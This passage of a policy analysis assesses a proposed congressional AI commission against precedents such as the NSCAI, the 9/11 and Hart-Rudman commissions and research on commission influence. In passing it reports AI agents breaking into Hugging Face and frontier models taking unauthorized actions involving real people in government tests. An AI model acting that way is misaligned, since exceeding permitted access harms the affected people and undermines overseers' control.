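The NSCAI sent Congress recommendations before issuing its final report, often with draft legislation attached. By the commission's own count, more than 19 of these recommendations became part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October*. Trump vetoed the act over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, two months before the final report.

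The act raised the Joint AI Center's position within the Pentagon. It also included the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, according to MeriTalk.

The following year, Reps. Jim Langevin (D-Rhode Island) and Elise Stefanik (R-New York) won 11 AI amendments to the House version of the next defense bill. Langevin said they came from the NSCAI's recommendations, Federal News Network reported. The advocacy group With Honor counted seven NSCAI priorities in the final act, but it included only provisions it had worked on, so its count doesn't show how many of the 11 amendments survived. The act also required the defense secretary to tell Congress whether the Pentagon intended to carry out each recommendation the commission had made to it, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute.

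This is a respectable record, largely because Congress passes a defense bill every year and Langevin and Stefanik both sat on the committee that writes the House version. The measures were also fairly easy to accept because they reorganized offices, coordinated research or ordered studies, and imposed no duty on any AI company.

Congress was slower to provide funding. The NSCAI had proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI. More than three years later, a group of senators was still asking their colleagues to reach that level "as soon as possible".

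### Conflicts of interest

Four large technology companies had people on a 15-member commission whose report advised the government to spend more on AI. Defense One (2021) wrote that this raised questions about whose values the report represented. John Davisson of EPIC accepted that industry deserved a voice but said the commission should have included more people from human rights and civil society groups, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021).

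Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, replied that the commission had consulted civil society and academics and that he had abstained on some recommendations. He and Andrew Moore of Google did not take part in approving chapters 2 and 11, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Those chapters covered the military's digital infrastructure and federal support for AI research, both of which could bring business to cloud computing companies.

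Abstaining works when a conflict affects two chapters out of 16. On Baird's AI Commission, executives of AI developers would have a conflict of interest in nearly every recommendation about audits, liability or permission to release a model. If they abstained each time, they would have little role on the commission.

Schmidt attracted the most criticism. While he led the commission, he invested in AI companies, including Beacon, a freight business. The Denver Gazette, summarizing a CNBC report, found no evidence that he had broken ethics rules. But Walter Shaub, an ethics expert, told reporters that the investments were technically legal but "not the right thing to do". Senator Elizabeth Warren (D-Massachusetts) wrote to the Pentagon that companies Schmidt had invested in had won multimillion-dollar defense contracts (Senator Warren's office, 2022). She thought this might have conflicted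 with his role on the NSCAI and on another advisory board.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported that NSCAI staff were asked to help find people in China's AI industry for Schmidt to meet privately, while he was warning American officials about that industry. As a temporary government employee, he could not lawfully use staff for personal purposes, but the group said only that the request raised "potential ethical concerns".

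Schmidt filed a 38-page financial disclosure, much longer than those of his fellow commissioners, but the government withheld all of it when EPIC asked for the commission's records. This suggests that if Congress wants readers of the AI Commission's report to judge its members' motives, it would have to require that AI executives' disclosures be published, not just filed with an ethics official.

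Critics could easily dismiss the report as the work of people who would profit from it, and a commission whose main job is to build agreement needs to avoid that. The recommendations weren't necessarily wrong, and many people with no financial stake also thought the United States should invest more in AI.

After the commission closed, Schmidt, Work and the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from Schmidt's fund. Like the former members of the 9/11 Commission, they could keep campaigning for their recommendations. EPIC notes that the new group published a post that attributed protective AI regulation partly to "virtue signaling".

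### The lawsuit over open meetings

During its first year, the NSCAI met in private and received more than 100 briefings, but published few details. In February 2019, EPIC began asking for the commission's records and access to its meetings, and it sued on September 27.

The Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies of the executive branch, so the case depended on whether the NSCAI was one. The 2018 law described the commission as an "independent establishment" in that branch. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, 2019), decided December 3, Judge Trevor McFadden held that the commission was an agency and refused to dismiss EPIC's claims. The commission began releasing records in late January 2020.

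The second dispute was about whether the open-meeting rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act also applied. The commission argued that it could not be subject to both laws at once. McFadden disagreed in *EPIC v. AI Commission*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on June 1, 2020. He explained that a body could obey both laws, because the Freedom of Information Act covers records that already exist, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to future meetings and documents. He ordered the NSCAI to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

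The commission then held five public sessions, streamed live, with about 15 hours of discussion. In its final report, it cited those sessions and more than 2,500 pages of released material as signs of its commitment to transparency, though it had argued in court that it did not have to obey either law. Openness evidently did not keep the commission from finishing its work or winning support for it in Congress. EPIC and the government settled the case in July 2021, according to *EPIC’s Winning Case Against AI Commission Comes to a Close* (EPIC, 2021).

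After suing, EPIC waited four months for the first records and eight months for the order to open the meetings. A commission with six months to write its first report could finish it before a court ruled. The law creating the commission would have to state any rules on openness clearly, because a lawsuit would probably come too late to correct them.

### The commission Congress did not create

In June 2023, Reps. Ken Buck (R-Colorado), Ted Lieu (D-California) and Anna Eshoo (D-California) proposed a second commission, on regulating AI. Lieu said Congress had to be "humble" about how much its members did not know, according to his office. Buck instead thought Congress was moving "too slow" and wanted a commission to speed it up, Fox News' *GOP Rep. Ken Buck discusses push for new AI commission* reported.

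The House's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) resembles Baird's proposal so closely that it could almost serve as a first draft. It provided for 20 members, ten from each party, with experience in computer science, civil society, industry or government. It set three deadlines:

- Six months after the last appointment, the commission would deliver an interim report, including "proposals for any urgent regulatory or enforcement actions".
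- Six months later, it would deliver a final report proposing a comprehensive and binding set of rules.
- A year after that, it would update its recommendations to reflect new developments.

The bill handled two problems better than Baird does. It barred any single professional background from supplying a majority of the members, so industry could not dominate the commission. It also stated that Congress should be free to pass AI laws before the reports arrived, which would have made it harder to use the commission as an excuse for waiting.

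The bill also had weaknesses. The six months would have begun only after every member was appointed, so one party leader could have delayed the first report by leaving a seat empty. The bill provided no money or subpoena power. If a company refused to hand over documents, the commission could only inform congressional committees and investigators.

The bill had 11 sponsors, six Democrats and five Republicans. The House sent it to the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists no further action. If the bill had become law that day and its deadlines had been met, Congress would have received proposed binding rules by August 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those rules might have become outdated, but the update would have followed in August 2025.

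### The Senate and House reports

Party leaders in the same Congress used groups of sitting lawmakers instead of a commission. No law created these groups, so none of them meets the Congressional Research Service's definition of a congressional commission. They could begin without approval from both chambers or a president's signature, but they had no independent members.

In the Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer (D-New York) formed a working group with Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico), Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Mike Rounds, who later co-sponsored the bill for a commission on AI and the economy. They held nine closed forums with company executives, researchers, labor leaders and civil rights groups, and published a "roadmap" in May 2024.

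Severe risk was one topic among many in the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The senators asked committees to consider when developers should have to test models before release, but did not answer the question themselves. They did set a spending target, adopting the NSCAI's figure of $32 billion a year. A critical reading, *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, complained that they had started with the number and then attached a list of things they wanted, without saying what each would cost. It also warned that the dangers of AI would arrive much faster than Congress could legislate.

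House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February 2024. The two leaders asked it for guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals" developed with the relevant committees. Lieu and Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-California) co-chaired it.

The task force published its report on December 17. The report had 253 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). The sitting Congress ended 17 days later, which left no time to turn the recommendations into bills.

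The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety rules, called the analysis thoughtful but thought it had missed the most important subject. In *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (Center for AI Policy, 2025), the group pointed out that the report used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. That is striking for a report of that length whose authors were supposed to consider safety, although a word count is a crude test, since a report can discuss a danger under another name.

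The group wrote in *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* that the next Congress had to move from studies to action. But in *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025), it also asked for more study, because it considered the first report incomplete.

Neither report led directly to a major law on AI safety. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has taken place in the annual defense bill. One exception was the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That law did not regulate how developers test or control their most capable models.

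### The House Democrats' commission

In December 2025 Jeffries announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Lieu, Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) and Valerie Foushee (D-North Carolina) became its co-chairs. They were to spend 2026 building the party's expertise, with help from industry, other interested groups and congressional committees.

Despite its name, this was a party working group, not the kind of independent body Baird wants. Critics objected to its members' ties to the technology industry. Gottheimer, for example, worked at Microsoft before he entered Congress. Its leaders have still proposed strict rules. In 2026 Gottheimer sponsored a bill to require government reviews of new models, and Lieu sponsored one that would let the government order a shutdown.

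A commission of Democrats cannot show that Republicans agree with its advice. It may still matter more than its critics expected in 2025, because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They could turn its work into bills at once, but would need Republican votes to make them law.

### Study or agreement?

The table compares these efforts with Baird's proposal on four points.

| Effort | Severe risk in its mandate | Outside members | Deadline for a first report | Route to a vote |
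|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | Mainly military risks | All 15 | Six months from the law; missed | Draft provisions for the defense bill |
| National AI Commission Act | Powerful general-purpose systems and "unacceptable" uses | Experts from four fields | Six months from the last appointment | None |
| Senate working group | One topic among many | None | None in law | Suggestions to committees |
| House task force | Safety in general | None | None in law | Suggestions to committees |
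| House Democrats' commission | Not the main focus | None | None in law | Bills by its own members |
| Baird's AI Commission | Central | Some | Six months | None specified |

Baird's commission would be the first official body with severe AI risk as its central subject. Like the NSCAI, it would have no guarantee that Congress would vote on its proposals. The NSCAI's subject fitted the defense bill that Congress passes every year, and two members of the committee responsible for that bill took up its proposals. An AI commission could try the same route for rules on military AI or government testing. Rules for private companies would fit less easily into a defense bill, and more committees would claim jurisdiction over them.

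Congress seems to have lacked agreement more than study. When both parties already wanted something, such as a stronger AI office in the Pentagon, the NSCAI's advice became law before its final report was ready. When they disagreed, long reports tended to record the disagreement. The House task force gave preemption its own chapter and recommended studying the existing rules. Almost two years later, the FRONTIER Act apparently lost the support of Obernolte, who had co-chaired the task force, over preemption. He knew the subject as well as anyone in Congress, so another report was unlikely to change his mind.

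However, Lieu was right in 2023 that lawmakers knew little about AI, and much of the best evidence on severe risk did not exist yet. The task force could not have examined the Hugging Face break-in or METR's finding that AI was speeding up AI research.

Its work also seems to have prepared members to write legislation. Lieu and Obernolte later sponsored bills on frontier AI, and two other members, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are among the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act draft. This is a benefit of putting lawmakers on a commission, though it took more than a year and a half to appear.

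Schmidt and Work argued in the NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that leaders could not wait for complete knowledge. They quoted Henry Kissinger as saying that by the time leaders know most, they have often lost the chance to act. Congress has shown that it can write an AI bill quickly when its members agree. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Obernolte and Trahan turned their discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks and found four more sponsors from both parties.

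## How often commissions lead to law

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often a commission's proposals become law, but researchers have tracked what happened to the recommendations of particular groups of commissions. In an early study, Thomas Wolanin traced the government's response to 99 commissions. Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) reports that the president's administration or Congress acted on at least one important recommendation from roughly half of them. That is a generous test, since a commission could pass it even if the government ignored nearly everything else it proposed.

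Two later studies, both by political scientists, are more useful for judging Baird's proposal because they cover national security, the field of her two precedents. Amy Zegart found that almost nothing came of the proposals she tracked, while Jordan Tama concluded that commissions often bring about important reforms.

### Zegart's count of recommendations

Zegart wanted to know why the intelligence agencies had not adapted to terrorism before September 11, 2001. In *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007), she collected 12 unclassified studies from the preceding decade that had called for reform. Six came from bipartisan commissions such as Aspin-Brown, three from think tanks, and three from within the government. The studies made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about intelligence.

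She traced what happened to each recommendation by reading government documents and interviewing people who had worked on the studies or in the agencies concerned. At least two sources judged each recommendation. When they disagreed, she used the more favorable answer, and she dropped 25 recommendations whose outcome she could not determine.

| What agencies did before the attacks | Intelligence recommendations | Share |
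|---|---|---|
| Carried out fully | 35 | 10% |
| Carried out partly | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| Nothing | 268 | 79% |

Several of the 35 successes were only minor recommendations for more study. Zegart chose sources who were more likely to overstate progress than understate it, so the true record was probably no better than her figures.

The 10 percent figure does not measure the chance that a commission's proposal will become law, because many of the recommendations needed only an agency decision and half of the studies did not come from commissions. The count also gives a small change in personnel rules the same weight as a major reorganization.

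The studies largely agreed. About 84 percent of the intelligence recommendations dealt with four problems: personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, setting priorities, and human spying. Zegart blames the failure to act on agencies that resisted change, politicians whose own interests worked against reform, and a divided system of government that makes legislation difficult. Baird hopes a commission will produce consensus on AI, but the government did little about intelligence in the 1990s even though a dozen panels came close to consensus.

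### Tama's study of influence

Tama examined all 51 national security commissions that reported between the start of the Reagan administration in 1981 and the end of 2006. He counted only temporary advisory panels that included at least one private citizen and had to finish within four years. He left out the base-closing commissions because they had more than advisory power.

Tama measured a commission's success in two ways, according to a set of reviews by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, which includes his reply. He checked whether the government had adopted the commission's main proposals, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission had the highest, 4.61, and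 a panel on women in the armed forces had the lowest, 1.33. Aspin-Brown scored 2.78.

Three conditions made a commission more likely to change policy:

- **A crisis.** Commissions that followed a disaster or a government scandal did better than "agenda commissions", which Congress or the executive branch sets up in calmer times to promote a policy. A crisis makes it harder to defend leaving things as they are.
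- **Creation by the executive branch.** Presidents and department heads can appoint members faster than Congress can, and they tend to choose people who disagree less. Their commissions are therefore more likely to report before public attention moves on.
- **A narrow mandate.** Members can agree more easily on a small subject, and can campaign for their proposals more effectively.

Tama compares two panels created after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in August 1998. The executive branch created one, which led to important improvements in embassy security. Congress created the other to study terrorism more generally, and it did not bring about reform. The comparison is helpful because both panels followed the same attack, but the successful one also had a narrower subject, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from who created each panel.

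The 9/11 Commission is an exception to two of the three findings. Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate, yet it received the highest score. Tama attributes this to the scale of the attacks, the unity of the commissioners and their long campaign for their proposals.

#### Why the two studies differ

Tama offers two reasons why his conclusions are much more favorable than Zegart's. Most of the studies she examined appeared in years without a major crisis, when his theory predicts they would have little effect. He also counts a proposal as a success once the government adopts it, while she asks whether agencies carried it out.

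The second difference affects how the 9/11 Commission is judged. By Tama's standard, the law that followed its report was a great success. But *Spying Blind* reports that a year after the law passed, the former commissioners gave the government a D for information sharing. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a commission can help produce a law, especially after a disaster, but the law may change much less than lawmakers intended.

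#### How far to trust the findings

Tama's ratings depend on few interviews, between two and 20 per commission, with a median of six. Loch Johnson, who worked for Aspin-Brown, objects that a commission on terrorism scored 3.08, higher than Aspin-Brown, although the government had adopted none of the terrorism commission's main proposals a year and a half later. Johnson is not neutral about Aspin-Brown, but his criticism of the scores is fair. People who served on a commission may also overrate what it achieved.

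A commission's effect is even harder to separate from that of the crisis that prompted it. A disaster makes Congress more likely both to create a commission and to pass a law, so the two would often appear together even if the commission contributed nothing. Tama used statistical tests that allow for other influences, but 51 cases is a small sample for such tests, and no one can observe what Congress would have done in 2004 without the 9/11 Commission.

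His sample also contains no commissions on domestic policy. Tama expects his argument to apply to them, but he acknowledges in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) that reform is simpler when it does not directly affect most people's standard of living. Many national security commissions advised the government on reorganizing itself, whereas Baird's would advise it on imposing duties on some of the country's richest companies, which can lobby against its recommendations.

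### How a commission can change the outcome

The best evidence that commissions matter comes from individual cases in which officials can say what would have happened without the commission. In early 2004 the chief US weapons inspector told Congress that he had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Within days President Bush set up a commission on the intelligence failure, mainly to relieve political pressure in an election year. Democrats complained that its mandate did not cover how the White House had used the intelligence.

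The panel, known as the Robb-Silberman Commission, issued a unanimous report with 74 proposals in March 2005. Bush's homeland security adviser then met frequently with agency heads to press them to act. Within a year, the FBI had combined its intelligence and counterterrorism work in a new branch, over its director's objections, and the Justice Department had a new national security division.

Officials told Tama that these changes would not have happened without the commission. One was a senior FBI official, who had no obvious reason to flatter the commission because the bureau had opposed its advice. The White House had not considered reorganizing on that scale before the report, so the scandal alone does not explain the changes.

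The commission succeeded even though Bush had created it largely to protect himself. Tama thinks such panels have influence mainly because of their political credibility, and less because of their expertise. When prominent people from both parties sign the same report, lawmakers can support its proposals with less fear of attack. In the early 1980s, for example, a commission led by Alan Greenspan gave President Reagan and congressional Democrats the political cover they needed to compromise on Social Security.

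Members also start from the same facts, because they hear the same witnesses and often spend dozens of hours together in private. More than two-thirds of the panels Tama studied reached unanimous conclusions. Others had already suggested most of the panels' recommendations, but the panels added agreement from both parties.

### Two commissions that Congress did not forget

The US Commission on National Security/21st Century is the clearest example of a panel whose proposals had to wait for a crisis. The executive branch set it up, and former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman led it. In early 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned that a direct attack on American soil was "likely over the next quarter-century", and it proposed a new agency for homeland security. Few news organizations covered the report, and President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined a briefing on it.

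The attacks came about eight months after the warning. Senator Joseph Lieberman then invited Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. The bill led to the creation of the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, which combined about 22 organizations and 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

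That may be too strong. After the attacks, Congress would probably have reorganized something. The commission more plausibly influenced which reorganization Congress chose, because a detailed bipartisan proposal was ready when lawmakers wanted one. Zegart's count, which stops at the attacks, would miss this effect. But the report did nothing to prevent the attack it had predicted, and Baird wants Congress to act on AI before a disaster.

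The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had an easier time, although it did not follow a single disaster like September 11. Congress created it in the same 2018 defense law as the AI security commission, and it worked from 2019 to 2021 on how to defend the country against cyberattacks. Its members included sitting lawmakers such as Senator Angus King (I-Maine), one of its two chairmen. After closing as a government body, it continued as a nonprofit that tracks the progress of its proposals.

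By 2025 the government had fully carried out about 35 percent of the commission's 82 original recommendations, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025). Another 34 percent were close to completion and 17 percent were on track. These figures measure implementation, including of proposals that did not need a new law, so they do not show how many Congress enacted.

A year earlier, 48 percent of the recommendations had been fully implemented. Nearly a quarter of those then lost that status, the first large reversal since tracking began. CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission* reports that the main causes were cuts to budgets, staff and cyber diplomacy. If Baird's commission persuaded Congress to strengthen CAISI, a later administration could weaken it with similar cuts.

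The Solarium's 35 percent is well above Zegart's 10 percent, but the commission's own successor graded its results, and the two projects used different standards. Still, the record is better than Tama's findings would suggest for a commission created by Congress with a broad subject. Its lawmaker members probably helped, since they could turn proposals into bills themselves.

Sitting lawmakers helped less on the federal debt commission that President Obama appointed in 2010. Twelve of its 18 members served in Congress. Only 11 members approved the final plan, and Congress did not enact it. Tama considers the split predictable because lawmakers face the same party pressures on a commission as elsewhere. He would have chosen respected former members of Congress instead. But a former commission director writing for the Hoover Institution argued that 11 votes for such a controversial package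 exceeded all reasonable expectations.

Lawmakers are therefore probably most useful on a commission when the parties have not taken firm positions. If committee leaders sat on the AI Commission, they could help turn an agreement on testing into law, but they might also bring the dispute over preemption into its work.

### Delay, blame and vague agreement

When John McCain proposed a commission on the financial crisis during the 2008 campaign, Obama called it "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". Many people share that view of commissions. A lawmaker who wants to avoid voting on an AI bill could say it would be irresponsible to act before the experts report. By the time they did, the public might have lost interest, and an industry opposed to the bill would have had more time to organize.

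Supporters of commissions can answer that the motive for creating one does not determine its effect. Bush wanted to relieve pressure in 2004 but ended up overruling the FBI director. Zegart, despite her bleak figures, writes that national security commissions serve only to deflect blame or delay action "far less often" than most people believe.

A commission causes harmful delay only if Congress would otherwise have acted. In 2023 the House passed neither the National AI Commission Act nor a major law on AI safety, so a commission would have postponed very little. The objection that a commission would delay legislation is stronger now, because lawmakers have written detailed bills that they could be debating while a commission works.

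The law creating the commission could specify, as the 2023 bill did, that committees need not wait for the report, but that could not force a reluctant chair to schedule a vote. Baird wants some measures immediately, so she evidently does not intend the commission to delay everything, but she does not propose such a rule.

A commission also spreads responsibility. That can make it easier for lawmakers to cast an unpopular vote, but it can also let them avoid voting. Congress can praise the report, the president can promise to study it, and voters will find it hard to tell who failed to act. Wright, comparing commissions for Just Security, observes that politicians can use them to insulate themselves from a difficult subject.

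Members who want a unanimous report may also get one by leaving out whatever they disagree on. On AI, nearly everyone could sign a call for "appropriate" third-party audits. The disputes are over who hires the auditor and whether a bad result can stop a release. A report that avoided those questions would not help Congress settle them. According to Holsti and colleagues, William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, thought one panel had little effect because it offered no single "big recommendation" for the public to notice.

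A blunt report doesn't guarantee legislation either. After riots in Detroit in 1967, President Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission, which blamed white institutions for creating and maintaining the ghetto. Its report embarrassed Johnson, who would have had to act on it. It sold more than two million copies but, according to Tama, produced no significant changes in policy.

### How Baird's design scores

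Tama's three main conditions, together with others that he and his reviewers consider important, give a rough way to score the AI Commission.

| Condition for influence | Baird's proposal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A recent disaster or government scandal | Alarming incidents, but little damage | Partly met |
| Creation by the executive branch | Creation by Congress | Not met |
| A narrow mandate | Four broad questions | Not met |
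| A quick report | Six months, but only after a law and appointments | Partly met |
| Independent, prominent members from both parties | Bipartisan, but with lawmakers and AI developers | Partly met |
| A unanimous report | No voting rule | Unknown |
| A champion inside the government | Committee leaders as members | Met |
| A campaign after the report | No plan | Unknown |

The lack of a crisis is the most serious weakness, since Tama considers a crisis the most important condition. The Hugging Face break-in was hardly a disaster or a government scandal, so by his definition the AI Commission would probably be an agenda commission, which usually changes little.

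Asking President Trump to appoint the commission would not be enough to fix the second weakness. Robb-Silberman succeeded partly because the White House pushed agencies to follow its advice. A commission that Trump appointed might work quickly, but he has opposed new rules for AI companies and would be unlikely to push for a report that recommended them.

Baird's mix of lawmakers and outside members is a compromise. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Membership and Appointment Authority to Advisory Commissions, Boards, and Groups* (2015) explains that panels made up only of lawmakers give Congress more control, panels of private citizens can bring broader expertise, and mixed panels have some of both advantages. But Baird's outside members would not necessarily be independent. Forum and Hesstvedt (2026) find that party considerations influence appointments to supposedly neutral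 advisory commissions, even in democracies known for appointing people on merit.

Several of the weaknesses are easy to reduce. Limiting the first report to one or two subjects would help the members agree and meet their deadline. Congress could also fund a small staff for a year after the report to help the members explain and defend it. The report could include a finished bill. If Congress ignored it, as it ignored Hart and Rudman in early 2001, lawmakers would still have a text ready when an accident made them want to legislate.

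## A commission compared with a committee, more staff or immediate legislation

Baird published her essay 11 days before an election that changed who would decide on her proposal. By early December no lawmaker or organization appeared to have responded publicly. That isn't evidence that anyone had considered and rejected the idea, because the essay ran in a specialist outlet while most of Congress was campaigning. Members of Congress were already arguing about how to organize their work on AI, but they mostly discussed a new committee, more experts on their own staff, and immediate votes on existing bills.

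### Who will decide

Democrats won both chambers by wide margins and take control on January 3, 2027. The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* reported gains of at least 40 House seats and seven Senate seats while some races were still undecided.

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. But the poll combined the two subjects, and a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about rogue agents. Wiblin cites a more relevant finding in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

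Democratic leaders had not settled on a method by early December. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1, and he had not said whether he wanted a new committee. His spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" developed with the incoming committee heads, which suggests that he prefers to use existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a select committee but had not committed to one. President Trump, who can veto any bill, will still be in office throughout the new Congress.

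### A select or joint committee

Several senators want a committee devoted to AI. Ruben Gallego (D-Arizona) asked for one on September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He wanted the Senate's party leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee at the start of the next Congress, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

Ben Ray Luján (D-New Mexico) made the same request on September 24 and gave fuller reasons. He wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", since it affects biotechnology, energy, financial markets and jobs as well as national security. Task forces and caucuses had helped lawmakers learn about AI, but he thought only a standing institution could build expertise, keep up oversight and produce bipartisan legislation. He cited the July break-ins by AI agents and British government tests in which frontier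 models took unauthorized actions involving real people. He also cautioned Congress against assuming that every prediction about AI would come true.

Luján describes the problem much as Baird does, but the committee he proposes would have no outside members. He did not specify its jurisdiction in his letter, but he wrote that it would "complement, not displace" existing committees by holding hearings, coordinating work and recommending policy. If it had no other powers, other committees would still have to approve any bill, and it would have the same main weakness as Baird's commission.

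In November, John Hickenlooper (D-Colorado) wrote to both candidates to lead the Senate Democrats, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to propose a select committee, and he withheld his endorsement. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything", he said of the three years since Democrats formed their AI working group, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

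Van Hollen replied with a plan described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). He would move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate immediately, create a bipartisan joint committee to work on longer-term rules with a range of experts, and strengthen existing committees' oversight. He lost to Schumer eight days after the plan became public, so the joint committee no longer has the backing of a prospective majority leader.

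Baird's own think tank, the Center for American Progress, also favors a committee. After her essay appeared, it published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which describes the threat from automated AI research as serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A think tank's fellows do not have to agree with its papers, and this one covers a single danger, while Baird's four questions range from the powers of agencies to alliances. But automated AI research is the danger for which time seems shortest, and if a joint select committee is the best chance of addressing it, a commission is at most the second best.

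Such a committee could have real power. In 2011 Congress asked a joint select committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to propose a way to reduce the federal deficit. If a majority of its members had approved a plan, both chambers would have had to vote on it, without amendments or a filibuster. Baird's commission has no comparable route to a vote, but a guaranteed vote was not enough to make the parties agree in 2011. The committee deadlocked and proposed nothing.

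Committees are also quicker to create than a commission. One chamber can set up a select committee by itself, and the two chambers can create a joint committee with a resolution that does not go to the president. The House normally decides on its select committees in the rules package it adopts when a new Congress meets, so Democrats could have one for AI in the first days of January. In the Senate, opponents could filibuster the resolution, so Democrats would need some Republican support.

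### Why committee chairs resist

The heads of existing committees have the most to lose. Ted Cruz (R-Texas), who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to an Associated Press story that WFTV carried. Democrats about to become chairs were also cautious. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming head of the Finance Committee, wanted to "see the specifics". Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead the committee on health and labor, said AI had to be a priority "no matter what particular way we end up approaching it".

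The incoming House committee leaders who lobbied against a select committee had their own jurisdictions to protect, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Some incoming chairs have already worked on AI. Zoe Lofgren (D-California), poised to lead the Science Committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. She and Frank Pallone (D-New Jersey), the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, became co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission because of their committee posts, as Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reported.

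There are reasons beyond self-interest to object to a new committee. Existing committees know the agencies that would enforce an AI law, while a new panel would have to learn about them as its members argued over its jurisdiction. Lawmakers can also oppose a new committee and still support regulation. Cruz has said he hopes for progress on a bill that Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) is writing, which would require developers to test models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers, according to Hindustan Times.

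A speaker can satisfy committee chairs by creating a select committee that cannot write bills. Nancy Pelosi did this in 2007 with a select committee on global warming, after John Dingell, the chairman of Energy and Commerce, objected. The select committee held hearings, but the House's main climate bill went through Energy and Commerce in 2009. Republicans closed the select committee when they took the House in 2011. An AI committee with the same limits could educate members and keep the subject in the news, but it would not solve the problem Luján described.

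Baird's commission would threaten committee chairs less than a select committee with full powers would, because it would be temporary and could not take bills away from their committees. She would also make some of them members. But the commission would depend on the same chairs to turn its report into law.

### Experts inside Congress

A commission would give Congress expertise for perhaps a year, but other reformers want Congress to have its own permanently. In a parliamentary system, civil servants in the executive branch develop more of the policy behind laws, while in the US system Congress writes them. Kevin Kosar, a scholar of Congress quoted in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, points out that lawmakers and their aides are not usually at the leading edge of technology. Congress has created agencies to support them, including the Congressional Research Service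 and the Government Accountability Office.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. Its specialists studied new technologies and usually set out several options for Congress without choosing one. In 1995 a new Republican majority led by Newt Gingrich ended the office's funding.

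Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) and Van Hollen all argue for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment. The federation says members of Congress who need to understand a technology "shouldn't have to rely solely on the sparknotes from a salesman".

Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by appointing a board and providing money. The office cost about $20 million a year before it closed. Unlike CAISI, it would answer to Congress, so a president could not redirect or close it by order. Its engineers could help a committee judge whether a company's safety tests were sound or its redactions reasonable.

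The old OTA's major studies often took more than a year, however, and a new office would first have to compete with AI companies for staff. The Government Accountability Office has had a technology assessment team since 2019, so Congress might get help sooner by enlarging it. Either option would give Congress better analysis, but neither office would try to negotiate an agreement between the parties, which is what Baird mainly wants from a commission.

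The simplest way to add expertise is to hire more specialists for the standing committees. Committee aides draft bills and prepare questions for witnesses, and an incoming chair can recruit them in January without a new law. But they work for the chair or a senior minority member of one committee, so each party gets its own experts and nobody is responsible for the subject as a whole.

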